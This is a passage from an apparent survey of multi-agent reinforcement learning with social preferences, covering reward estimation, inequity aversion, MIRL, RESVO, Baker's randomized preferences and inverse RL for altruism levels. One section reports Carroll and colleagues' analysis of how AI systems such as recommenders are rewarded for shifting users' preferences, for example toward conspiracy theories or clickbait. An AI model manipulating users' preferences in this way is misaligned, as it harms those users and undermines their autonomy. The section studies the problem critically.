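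2. It applies this model to another agent's observations and actions, which gives the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
3. It uses the estimates in a social preference as if they were the other agent's true rewards.

An agent that spends all its time cleaning could forget the value of apples, so each agent also stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps learning from them.

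The estimates can enter learning in two places. In the reward-based variant, the agent's reward includes the social term. If the agent sees another agent eat an apple, its estimate of that agent's running reward rises by 1 and its penalties change accordingly. An optional look-ahead adds the value the agent would expect in the other's position, so that it does not treat a cleaner as badly off when apples are about to grow.

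The update-based variant leaves the agent's reward unchanged, but when the agent updates its policy, it judges each action partly by how much better the others fared than it would have expected in their position. If it cleaned the river and another agent's prospects improved, it becomes more likely to clean again. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure does not maximise any fixed objective.

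The experiments tested both variants with inequity aversion, SVO and simple benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average running reward. The games were Clean Up with five agents, Commons Harvest with seven, and Escape Room with five. In Escape Room, at least three agents must pull a lever at the same moment to open a door, and each loses 1 for doing so. Every agent at the door then earns 10. The best possible total is 17, with two agents earning 10 and three losing 1.

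Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings using three training runs and then did eight new runs. The table gives the average total return, then the worst-off agent's return.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 / −0.3 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 / −1 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 15.7 / −1 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 9 |
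| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 / −1 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 / −1 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0 |

In Clean Up, benevolent agents with access to true rewards produced more apples than any other agents in the table, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and at least one ate nothing. Kim and Sycara saw a similar split when they trained four agents on the group's average return. One agent came to monopolise the apples while another mostly cleaned.

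Inequity-averse agents using their own estimates produced the best result in the study. Together they earned about 12% less than that total, but their worst-off member earned almost as much as the average of 271. Their two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40%.

This comparison doesn't show that hidden rewards are better than visible ones, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. Without it, their total in Clean Up was about half as large, and lower than that of the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards get in the way because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning. When they set a high penalty for being ahead, agents with true rewards stopped eating altogether. But the look-ahead addresses exactly this problem, and the agents with true rewards didn't have it.

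The results with seven agents are less clear. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards but no look-ahead collected 1,069 apples, compared with 345 for those that used true rewards. The two groups also used different weights, and Mohamed and colleagues say they have not isolated the cause of the difference.

The look-ahead becomes harmful when agents can see only the area around them. In that version of Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead received no reward, whether they used estimates or true rewards. The estimates remained accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The error arose when agents valued another agent's position using a view of an unfamiliar part of the map. Benevolent agents using the update-based variant still collected about 1,280 apples.

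The Commons Harvest results give the least support to the social preferences. Benevolent agents produced more than selfish ones, but their worst-off member ended up with less. With true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards lost heavily to fines. Their total averaged −1,935 but varied enormously between runs.

As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents whose social term only rescaled their own reward and ignored everyone else. Their total return was 302, and the worst-off agent's return was 31, higher than under any of the social preferences. They also had the highest Nash welfare in this game, so a fairer outcome here is not evidence that agents care about each other.

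### A ledger across episodes

In Escape Room, some agents have to pull the lever, so in every group that reaches the optimum, the worst-off agent loses 1. The agents could take turns over many episodes, but without further help the same three pulled the lever every time.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger, a running average of every agent's estimated returns over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead gets less credit for new gains:

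adjusted reward = reward − κ · (lead score) · (reward, if positive)

The lead score is L / (L + c), where L is the agent's average lead over the others, and c is the absolute value of its own average return plus the mean absolute value of the others' average returns. Suppose an agent and one other have each averaged 10, and the other three have each averaged −1. Then L is 8.25, c is 13.25, and the lead score is 0.38. At κ = 1, the agent's next 10 points count as 6.2. At κ = 4, they count as −5.3, so the agent would do better not to leave through the door.

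With five inequity-averse agents and κ = 1, the ledger raised the worst-off agent's return from −1 to 1.27. All eight runs met the criterion for sharing the lever role, up from none, but the total return fell from 17 to 13.1.

The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently without regard to what the others were doing. If agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull in 18% of episodes, which matches the observed result. In a related test, replacing the private ledgers with a shared record of true returns barely changed the total. The agents already had enough information about who had been pulling the lever, but they had no way to coordinate who should pull it next.

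Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 settings of the ledger in Clean Up, on agents that left most of the cleaning to two members, and none brought a clear improvement. They conclude that the ledger suits a role that agents can take in turns, whereas cleaning is continuous work.

### Agents that want different things

An agent that judges others by its own rewards will misjudge those with different values. Suppose two agents eat three apples each, and the second values an apple three times as much as the first. Their true returns are (3, 9), but the first agent sees (3, 3) and the second sees (9, 9), so neither sees any inequality. The agents of Demir and colleagues would also count this split as fair, after rescaling, but the two agents here do so only because they can't see the difference in their returns.

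Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder case in Clean Up, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. In groups of inequity-averse agents, the worst-off agent earned 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true rewards. In groups of benevolent agents, the worst-off agent earned 101 with estimated rewards and 1 with true rewards.

The two agents with the higher value ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the return. This also happened when agents could see the true rewards. The misjudgement therefore made no difference here, but only because the agents that could see the difference in rewards did not act on it. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a stronger penalty for being ahead might have made them do so.

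The test also included only agents rewarded for the same things in different amounts. If one agent were rewarded for apples and another for untrampled grass, the first agent's reward model would record nothing when someone walked on the grass. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Demir and colleagues tested agents whose rewards come from different events.

### Sharing with strangers

In their main experiments, all three studies from 2026 scored agents in the groups they had trained with, where every member had the same kind of social preference. None of these experiments replaced a member with a selfish agent from outside the group, even though in 2018 Hughes and colleagues had described their guilty agents as quite exploitable.

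How an agent would respond to a newcomer depends partly on what it can perceive after training. The 2018 agents see everyone's running reward at every step, so they could learn to react when a newcomer pulls ahead. Mohamed and colleagues' agents use their reward models and ledgers only in training, and afterwards act on what they observe in the game. If a stranger ate all the apples while they cleaned, they would not detect the unfairness itself and would act as they had learned to in similar scenes.

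It is also unclear whether these agents have learned to share or only to do what earns the most reward in a particular game. In Clean Up, the combined utility of Wei and colleagues produced both the most even split and the highest total, so the agents' behaviour fits either description. A better test would offer trained agents a choice in which the equal split has the lower total, such as (5, 5) or (3, 9). The grid version of the Dictator game comes closest, since agents gave apples away even though this left them with less. But those agents had trained in that game with the penalty for being ahead, so the result doesn't show whether agents that learned to share in Clean Up would also share in other games.

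## Preferences that change during learning or use

Designers fix the preference weights of inequity-averse agents before training. Other researchers study three kinds of changing preferences. Some let agents adjust the weights in their own objectives while they learn. Others give agents new social preferences in every episode, so that each agent meets many kinds of partner. A third group studies people whose preferences change, perhaps because of what an AI system did.

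Suppose a household wants its orchard robot to collect apples and save battery power. The robot might put more weight on apples as it learns that its teammates already save enough power. Its training partners might be generous in one episode and selfish in the next. Or the household might decide halfway through the harvest that it cares more about saving power. Learning to work with varied partners does not teach the robot to detect a change in what the household wants.

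### Agents that adjust their own weights

Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams to complete a task while saving energy. The user sets a team preference, such as half the weight on each objective, which stays fixed throughout training. Each agent also has weights of its own, which start close to the team's and then change. One round of their method, MIRL, has four steps:

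1. The agents play a batch of episodes. A critic, a network that sees every agent's observations and actions during training, estimates the team's future return separately for each objective.
2. For each agent, the critic also estimates what the team would have earned if only that agent had acted differently, averaged over eight alternative actions. The agent's credit for an objective is the estimate for its actual action minus this average.
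3. The agent combines its credits using its own weights. If the result is positive, the action becomes more likely.
4. The agents play again with their updated policies. This time the team preference weights the credits, and the algorithm adjusts each agent's own weights according to how they affected the team's performance through step 3.

The slope that guides step 4 is a meta-gradient, which measures how a setting of the learning process affects the result of learning.

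Suppose a robot moves fast, and both it and the team put a weight of 0.5 on each objective. The critic estimates returns of −4 for the task and −3 for energy, compared with averages of −6 and −2 for the alternatives. The robot's credits are therefore +2 and −1, which give a weighted sum of 0.5, so the robot becomes more likely to move fast. With a weight of 0.6 on the task, the sum would have been 0.8, and the policy would have shifted further toward moving fast.

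If moving fast still has a positive credit under the team's weights in the second batch, a larger change would have helped the team, so the algorithm raises the robot's task weight. The adjustment is proportional to

task weight · energy weight · (task credit − energy credit) = 0.5 · 0.5 · (2 − (−1)) = 0.75

multiplied by how well the first policy update agrees with the direction that now helps the team. If moving fast now costs the team more than it gains, the agreement is negative and the task weight falls.

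In the static variant, each agent has one set of weights for all situations, and the adjustments to them are tiny. The optimiser starts by moving the parameter behind each weight by about 0.0001, which takes the task weight from 0.5 to 0.50005. Xia and Herrmann train a separate policy for each of 21 team preferences, and their settings allow at most about 1,200 rounds per policy. At that rate, the task weight would reach at most about 0.56. In the dynamic variant, a small network sets the weights at every step from what the agent has observed, and these weights shifted more in the paper's plotted example.

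The experiments used four tasks in a simple simulated world of moving particles. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination and has to communicate it. In Formation and Line, three agents space themselves evenly around a circle or along a line. The table gives each method's hypervolume, which is higher when the method offers a better range of trade-offs between task performance and energy use.

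| Task | PPO with a shared critic | Per-objective credit, team's weights | MIRL, static | MIRL, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| Reference | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |
| Formation | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |

Most of the improvement over PPO comes from assigning credit separately for each objective, and letting agents adjust their weights adds much less. The dynamic variant beats the team's fixed weights by 1.6% on Spread, 0.8% on Reference and Formation, and 0.4% on Line. On Reference it does no better than the static variant. Xia and Herrmann suggest that dynamic weights help on Spread because agents there must keep adjusting to one another's positions. This is plausible, but each result averages only three training runs, and outside Spread the gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

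Theory also gives a reason to expect small gains. If the critic's estimates were exact, the team's weights would give the direction that improves the team's score fastest, so different individual weights can help only by compensating for the critic's errors or for the finite size of real updates.

These weights set how much the team values task return relative to energy use. They don't account for how well each member does, so they are also not social preferences. The team's reward is the average over its members, so task returns of (3, 9) count as 6 and returns of (5, 5) count as 5. If both outcomes use the same energy, no weighting of task against energy favours the even split.

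### Weights that settle into roles

An earlier method lets agents learn how much weight to put on each other's rewards. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues train each agent to choose how much of its reward to keep and how much to give to each other agent. The agents learn from the rewards they keep and receive. They then play new episodes, and each adjusts its sharing to increase its own reward in those episodes. An agent that eats apples can therefore learn that rewarding a teammate for cleaning increases its own reward.

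The shares do not have to add up to 1. If the own rewards are (3, 9), the second agent can pass on a third of its 9 and still count all of it, so the two agents learn from rewards of 6 and 9. The sharing changes only what the agents learn from. Neither agent gives the other any apples, so their own rewards are still (3, 9).

Li and colleagues' method, RESVO, also pushes agents into a set number of roles, k, and keeps each agent's role steady over time. With ten agents in Clean Up and k = 2, it earned about twice as much as LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to sanction one another. Many agents cleaned under both methods, but under LIO they did not keep the same roles. RESVO still did well at k = 3 or 4. At k = 1 all agents learned similar roles, and at k = 9 some behaved almost at random. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how many roles the task requires.

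In an Escape Room with three agents, two had to pull a lever so that the third could leave and earn a reward of 10. LIO took about four times as much training as RESVO to converge, and its agents kept switching roles even then. RESVO settled on two fixed lever-pullers. These two passed rewards to the agent at the door, even though they were the ones helping it. This fixed that agent's role first and left the lever to the other two. The agents almost stopped sharing rewards once their roles had settled.

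Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles may be unfair because some agents earn less than others. Their method uses changing weights to reach a stable division of labour. This stability is useful when the job stays the same, but it would be a drawback if the people the agents serve wanted the agents to take turns.

### Social preferences that differ in every episode

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) assigns agents new preferences at the start of each episode. It divides them into random groups and trains each agent on a randomly weighted average of its group's rewards. Each agent sees only a noisy version of everyone's weights, and some agents see them more clearly than others.

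The same agent can therefore rank the same outcomes differently from one episode to the next. The agent that receives 3 prefers (3, 9) to (5, 5) if its weight on the other's reward exceeds 1/3, and the agent that receives 9 has the same preference if its weight is below 2/3.

Baker aimed to teach agents to reciprocate, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator loses 2. In a single round, an agent gains by cooperating, whatever the other does, if its weight on the other's reward is above 1/3, and by defecting if the weight is lower. Agents therefore meet both kinds of partner in training. Because agents in a group share each other's rewards, a partner's cooperation also suggests that the two are in the same group. An agent that cannot see the weights clearly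 thus has reason to watch what its partner does and respond in kind.

Baker then tested the agents with no social preferences and no noise. Ordinary selfish agents always ended up defecting against each other. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocating makes sense even for a selfish player, because episodes last ten rounds on average. Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, the agent earns about 20 by always cooperating and 4 by always defecting.

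Without the noise, reciprocity was less stable, and it never appeared when teammates also shared their rewards equally. In a three-player version, agents trained with noise learned to judge a stranger by how it had treated someone else, but agents trained without noise did not. Their memory for reputations was weaker. In a harder test, some agents cooperated up to 60% more often with a partner they had good past interactions with than with a known defector, but only after training that included many games against older versions of the agents.

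The method also produced alliances, which are not always fair. In Oasis, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two, and they can attack one another. Selfish agents died often and at similar rates. Training with random preferences raised the average reward and reduced deaths, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the remaining deaths in an episode because the other two had teamed up to keep it away from the food. Baker treats this as a success because the aim was to form teams, but the cooperation left the excluded agent worse off.

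Baker calls the results in Oasis preliminary. Training there took millions of episodes, and agents assigned to fixed teams still controlled the food better. All the experiments used small groups. Baker mentions that adding hostile preferences, under which agents gain from another's loss, made reputations emerge much more reliably, but gives no figures.

Madhushani and colleagues later used a similar idea. For each episode, they drew new partners for their selfish agent from a set with different social value orientations. Only the partners had social preferences, whereas Baker's agents had the random preferences themselves.

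More recent work produces reciprocity in other ways. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) trains agents to steer other learners towards outcomes that benefit both, without first preparing the agents through self-play. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) trains agents to cooperate based on reputation, and reports that they still cooperate when they cannot repay each other directly.

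The research above concerns partners whose preferences an agent does not know, and is less informative about partners whose preferences change. Baker's agents respond to behaviour, so they might adapt if a partner turned hostile halfway through an episode. But the preference weights stayed the same within each training episode, and in the main tests of reciprocity the partner followed one rule throughout.

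### When a system can change what people want

People's preferences pose a further problem because the system itself may change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of a single agent's decisions to cover this. In their model, an action can alter both the world and the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can therefore be good by the person's current standards and bad by their later ones.

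One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, then over three steps the system scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing them every time and 0 by never showing them. Adding up his ratings as though they all came from the same unchanging person is enough to reward the system for changing Bob, even if it has no goal of doing so.

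Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement do something close to this. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, and total clicks can rise if the system makes the user easier to please. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of models in which a person's preferences can change only once, permanently. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the change.

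Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead would never accept Bob's initial −100, but it might choose clickbait, which pleases users now and loses their trust later. Planning further ahead would reveal that loss of trust.

Learning what a person wants once and ignoring later changes also fails to solve the problem, although methods that infer preferences from behaviour often assume that preferences are fixed. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one even if he began to have doubts. The system may even have to change someone to satisfy their original wishes. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step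 at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count:

| Notion of alignment | What counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | Ignores earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still favour influence |
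| Natural shifts | The views the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving on these views, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The view at each moment, if the system leaves the course of preferences unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current view of the next step | Limits what the system can do, and still allows clickbait |
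| Privileged reward | One version of the person's views | Someone has to choose the version, and the system may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All views the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

The last of these accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction from every state of mind they could reach. Suppose inaction scores 5 by Bob's present standards and 5 by his possible future ones, or (5, 5). A policy that scores (3, 9) fails because it scores below inaction by his present standards, even though its total is higher. A policy that scores (6, 6) passes. In the conspiracy example, present Bob objects to every influence, so the system cannot act at all.

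This resembles dividing rewards fairly between agents. But when a team divides apples, its members exist before anyone chooses the split, whereas here the system's actions help determine which future Bob will exist, so a fair welfare function cannot settle the question in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical in many settings. They support this with small constructed examples, which show that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. Their model also assumes that the system already knows how people's preferences will change. Real systems would have to learn this, but they point out that even perfect knowledge would not settle whose judgement should count. They suggest extending the model to the changing preferences of groups.

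### Following a change of mind

Even without the problem of influence, a system has to detect when people want something new, and a team that adjusts its own weights does not necessarily do so. In MIRL, the network that sets an agent's weights receives only that agent's observations. If a household switched from saving power to wanting more apples, the network's input might not change, and the agents would keep adjusting their weights to serve the old team preference. Someone would have to notice the switch and load a policy trained for a different preference. Xia and Herrmann's 21 policies would make that replacement easy, but Xia and Herrmann did not test such a switch.

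In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) ask users what they want while the system runs. They simulated a traffic light at a crossing of two one-way roads and trained one network to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting. Every five seconds, each approaching driver votes for one of these goals, and the controller uses the votes to weight the two networks' scores for each action.

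Suppose 60% of the drivers vote for fewer stops. The stops network scores keeping the current light slightly higher than switching, at 0.55 to 0.45. The waiting network scores switching much higher than keeping, at 0.9 to 0.1. Weighted by the votes, keeping the light scores 0.6 · 0.55 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.37, and switching scores 0.6 · 0.45 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.63. The controller would keep the light if it followed only the majority's network, but it switches because the choice matters more to the minority.

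On its own, the stops network never switched, so cars on one road never stopped and those on the other waited forever. The waiting network kept switching, which caused many stops. Voting avoided both extremes, and weighting by share of votes usually worked better than majority rule. In light traffic, the voting method did worse than the better of the networks trained on fixed combinations of the two goals, but in heavy traffic it balanced the goals better than those networks did.

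Korecki and colleagues motivate the method with drivers who favour sustainability until they get stuck at a red light, and then care more about waiting. In their experiment, though, half of the simulated drivers always wanted fewer stops and half always wanted shorter waits, so the vote changed only because different cars approached the crossing. Korecki and colleagues leave drivers who change their minds to future work.

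The design should still handle some changes of mind, because a driver who votes differently at the next poll changes the weights immediately. It also avoids one of the incentives that Carroll and colleagues describe. The networks learn from stops and waiting times rather than from how well they satisfy the vote, so training does not reward them for making voters easier to please. But drivers can choose only between goals that already have a trained network. The poll also doesn't record why a vote has changed. If drivers on the blocked road got so used to waiting that they stopped voting for shorter waits, the controller would give shorter waits less priority.

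## Inferring social preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, called demonstrations. Unlike a poll, it does not require people to state what they want. In a group, IRL could help a robot work out what its human partner wants and how much the partner cares about everyone else.

### Why a helpful act is hard to interpret

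Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Koev (2026) mentions the extreme case of a reward that is always zero in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*. Every action is then equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

Researchers usually exclude this answer by assuming that agents choose better actions more often, but not always:

probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value of the action)

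The value of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it, and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. At β = 1, an agent whose two options differ in value by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. An observer can therefore infer differences in value from how often the agent chooses each action.

These values still don't determine the rewards. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between an orchard and a shed. An observer could add a bonus for entering the orchard and an equal penalty for leaving it. With a small correction for discounting, the two would cancel out and the robot's best behaviour would stay the same. The observer could do the same for any other place, so behaviour in one environment is compatible with many different sets of rewards.

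When several agents interact, their motives are ambiguous too. If an agent in Clean Up cleans the river instead of collecting apples, it may care about the others, who will eat the apples that grow as a result, or it may simply like cleaning. These two motives would lead to different behaviour if the other agents stopped wanting apples.

### An altruism level for each agent

Villin and Dimitrakakis separate the two motives with a simple model:

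effective reward of agent i = own reward of i + λ_i · (average own reward of the others)

Each agent acts to maximise its effective reward. A negative altruism level λ means the agent gains from the others' losses. The formula is the projection form of social value orientation on a different scale, where λ = 1 corresponds to an angle of 45°.

The model covers the full range from conflict to common interest. If all n agents have λ = −1, their effective rewards always sum to zero. If they all have λ = n − 1, each maximises the sum of everyone's own rewards, so they act as a fully cooperative team.

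An agent's own reward depends only on the state and on its own action. One agent can therefore help another only by changing the state, as a cleaner does by making apples grow.

### What a change of partner reveals

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play a two-player version of Clean Up in pairs. At some point A can either clean or pick apples, and cleaning lets its partner eat one more apple later. Let x be how much A likes cleaning for its own sake, compared with picking. The total advantage of cleaning is then

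x + λ · (what an apple is worth to the partner)

where λ is A's altruism level. Take β = 1 and ignore discounting. If A cleans 73% of the time when it plays with B, the advantage must be 1. If B's own choices show that an apple is worth 3 to B, then x + 3λ = 1.

Many combinations of x and λ satisfy this equation. A may be an altruist that finds cleaning unpleasant (x = −2, λ = 1) or a selfish agent that enjoys it (x = 1, λ = 0). It may even be a spiteful agent that enjoys cleaning enough to put up with helping B (x = 4, λ = −1).

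Now A plays with C, who values an apple at only 1. If A cleans 27% of the time, the advantage is −1, so x + λ = −1. Only x = −2 and λ = 1 satisfy both equations, so A is an altruist. If A had kept cleaning 73% of the time, the solution would have been x = 1 and λ = 0, and A would be a selfish agent that likes cleaning.

The example assumes the observer knows how much an apple is worth to B and to C. In general the observer has to infer this too, and B and C have altruism levels of their own. The observer therefore also needs to see B and C play together, so that each of the three agents appears with two different partners.

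The main theorem of Villin and Dimitrakakis generalises this. If n + 1 agents play an n-player game and each agent is observed in two groups that differ enough, their equilibrium behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every own reward up to a constant. Three well-chosen groups are enough for any n. Hidden altruism does not increase the variety of groups needed, because even an observer who already knew every λ would need the same variety to recover the own rewards.

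A rank condition defines what "differ enough" means. A's partner is part of A's environment, because the partner's policy affects the probabilities of moving between states. The condition combines these transition probabilities for both groups into one matrix, with a block of rows for each of A's actions. This matrix must have rank 2S − 1, the highest possible, where S is the number of states. If B and C behaved identically, A would face the same game twice and the rank would be too low. Partners with the same tastes can still meet the condition if they differ in altruism and therefore behave differently.

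Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice and that an observer can't freely choose agents to satisfy it. They suggest collecting demonstrations from as many groups as are available.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The argument relies on comparing A's behaviour across groups, so it holds only if A is equally altruistic in all of them. If A likes B better than C, it may clean more for B even when an apple is worth the same to both, and no single λ explains that pattern. Changing A's partners makes it possible to detect altruism, but it also means that friendships and grudges can distort the result.

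The model also assumes that all agents share the same β, meaning that they choose equally consistently. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to both B and C, but C has a β of only 1/3. C's choices look exactly like those of a more consistent agent to whom an apple is worth 1. A, an altruist with x = −2 and λ = 1, cleans 73% of the time with either partner. An observer who thinks that C cares less about apples will conclude that A's cleaning does not depend on how much its partner values them, and will classify A as a selfish agent that likes cleaning.

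The theorem's stated condition, which concerns only how the groups behave, also omits the requirement that the other agents care about what happens in the game. If B and C didn't care, A's altruism would never affect its choices, however differently B and C behaved. Villin and Dimitrakakis do rely on the other agents' rewards varying from state to state when they explain the theorem.

Even when all these assumptions hold, an observer can learn each agent's own reward only up to a constant, because adding the same amount to all of an agent's rewards doesn't change its choices. Behaviour can show how much each agent values an extra apple, but not which agent is better off. The same behaviour could come from agents with returns of (3, 9) or (9, 9). The missing constants don't affect λ, but calculating α-fair welfare or a measure of inequality requires them.

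### Two ways to estimate rewards and altruism

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agents' exact policies. In practice, an observer has only a limited number of recorded episodes, so Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods. Both start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of own rewards and altruism levels, then raise the probability of combinations that fit the episodes and lower that of the others. The prior on the altruism level λ is uniform between −5 and 5.

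The direct reward posterior (DRP) works as follows:

1. Propose own rewards and an altruism level for every agent.
2. For each group, compute the softened equilibrium that these would produce. This is a set of policies in which every agent follows the β formula in response to the others.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are under those policies, averaging over plausible values of β.
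4. Multiply this by the prior, adjust the proposal and repeat.

Finding a new equilibrium for every proposal takes a lot of computation. There can also be more than one softened equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as unique. For example, if two agents each earn 1 when they choose the same one of two options and nothing otherwise, the game has three softened equilibria once β exceeds 2. At β = 3, each agent chooses the first option 93% of the time in one equilibrium, 50% in another and 7% in the third. The method would have to pick one of these to predict behaviour from the rewards. The theorem should be less affected, since it starts from behaviour that the observer has already seen.

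The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) avoids computing equilibria:

1. For each group, find a range of policies that could have produced the recorded actions.
2. Propose own rewards and altruism levels.
3. Measure how far the policies from step 1 are from optimal under this proposal. The result is the gap.
4. Multiply the prior by exp(−c · gap), where c sets how strictly the method expects agents to behave well. Average over the policies, combine the groups, adjust the proposal and repeat.

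The gap has two versions. The QRE imitation gap is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best response. The policy stability gap compares each agent's policy with the one given by the β formula, using the values of the agent's actions under the group's current policies. It requires only those values, so it takes much less computation.

Suppose A cleans 73% of the time in some state. A proposal under which cleaning is better by 1 predicts exactly this rate at β = 1, so its gap is 0. A proposal under which A is indifferent predicts 50%, so its gap is 0.11 in Kullback–Leibler divergence. With c = 15, that gap multiplies the proposal's weight by about 0.19.

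Villin and Dimitrakakis present PORP as free of restrictive assumptions about rationality. That claim is too strong for the version that uses the policy stability gap, because the gap is zero exactly when agents play the softened equilibrium that DRP assumes. This version allows departures from that equilibrium but still treats it as ideal behaviour.

### Results on random games

The first experiments tested whether the methods could recover rewards and altruism levels that had been set in advance. The main set of games had three players, 512 states, five actions and randomly generated rules. Players were drawn from four agents with altruism levels ranging from −5 to 5, giving four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps, taken either from one group or split evenly across all four.

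One comparison method was MAMQL, introduced in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025). For each agent, it learns the value of each action, averaged over the other agents' likely actions. Each agent then has something like a single-agent problem, which MAMQL solves with a version of IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn looks for action values that would lead an agent to behave as in the demonstrations, then calculates the reward from those values. For example, if an action is worth 5 and the next state is worth 4, with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward must be 5 − 0.9 · 4 = 1.4.

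MAMQL imitated experts well in tests by Haynam and colleagues. Four simulated cars that learned from demonstrations at a junction earned an average reward of 1.71, compared with 1.72 for the experts. In a cooking game, MAMQL earned 13.2, the experts earned 24.3, and the next best method earned 8.5. The experts were trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues caution that people may have biases that the β formula can't capture.

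Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two earlier methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to their altruism model. They gave both methods the true value of β, which their own methods had to infer, but did not extend either to learn from several groups. The table shows the errors in λ, averaged over ten runs. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
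| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| PORP, QRE imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

PORP with the policy stability gap also recovered agents' own rewards most accurately. Its error on these rewards was about a seventh of its error with one group, and about 4% of MAMQL's.

PORP's error was 0.024 with demonstrations from four groups, compared with 0.855 for MAMQL with one. With the same single group, PORP's error was 0.352, so part of the improvement comes from the method and the rest from the additional groups. MAMQL might also have done better with demonstrations from four groups.

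DRP's error was only 0.059 with one group, which conflicts with the claim that varied groups are essential. The theorem doesn't explain this result. The true rewards were all 0 or 1 and the methods knew that rewards lay between these limits, so this knowledge and the prior may have made up for the lack of other groups. DRP was less reliable in smaller games with four players, where it got worse as the number of recorded episodes increased. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that equilibria become harder to fit to larger datasets. For the other methods, going from one group to five made a large difference in the four-player games.

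DRP should have had an advantage in these tests, because all the demonstrations came from the kind of softened equilibrium it assumes. PORP still did better, which is evidence that it is a practical way to compute an answer. But the tests don't show how well PORP handles agents that behave differently, which is its intended strength.

If "random guessing" means picking the altruism level λ uniformly from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 in λ. That is easily accurate enough to tell a strong altruist from an antisocial agent, but a miss of that size could confuse a selfish agent with a mildly altruistic one. Under the same assumption, always answering λ = 0 would give an error of 0.5, lower than MAMQL's 0.855.

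### New partners for antisocial chefs

A second experiment tested whether the inferred rewards are useful for building new agents. It used a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states, where two chefs at a time work together. They can pass each other ingredients, or get in the way by blocking the pot. One of the three chefs got a reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All were selfish or mildly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

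Villin and Dimitrakakis trained each method on 1,000 recorded episodes, then used it to create a new partner that replaced one chef. The partner kept the inferred own reward of the chef it replaced and weighted the other chef's inferred reward by a value they chose between −8 and 8. They compared this partner with an ideal one that knew the true rewards. They also included behaviour cloning, which only copies recorded actions, as a comparison. The errors below are averages over five runs, and lower is better.

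| Method | Own rewards | Partner's actions | Return of the other chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
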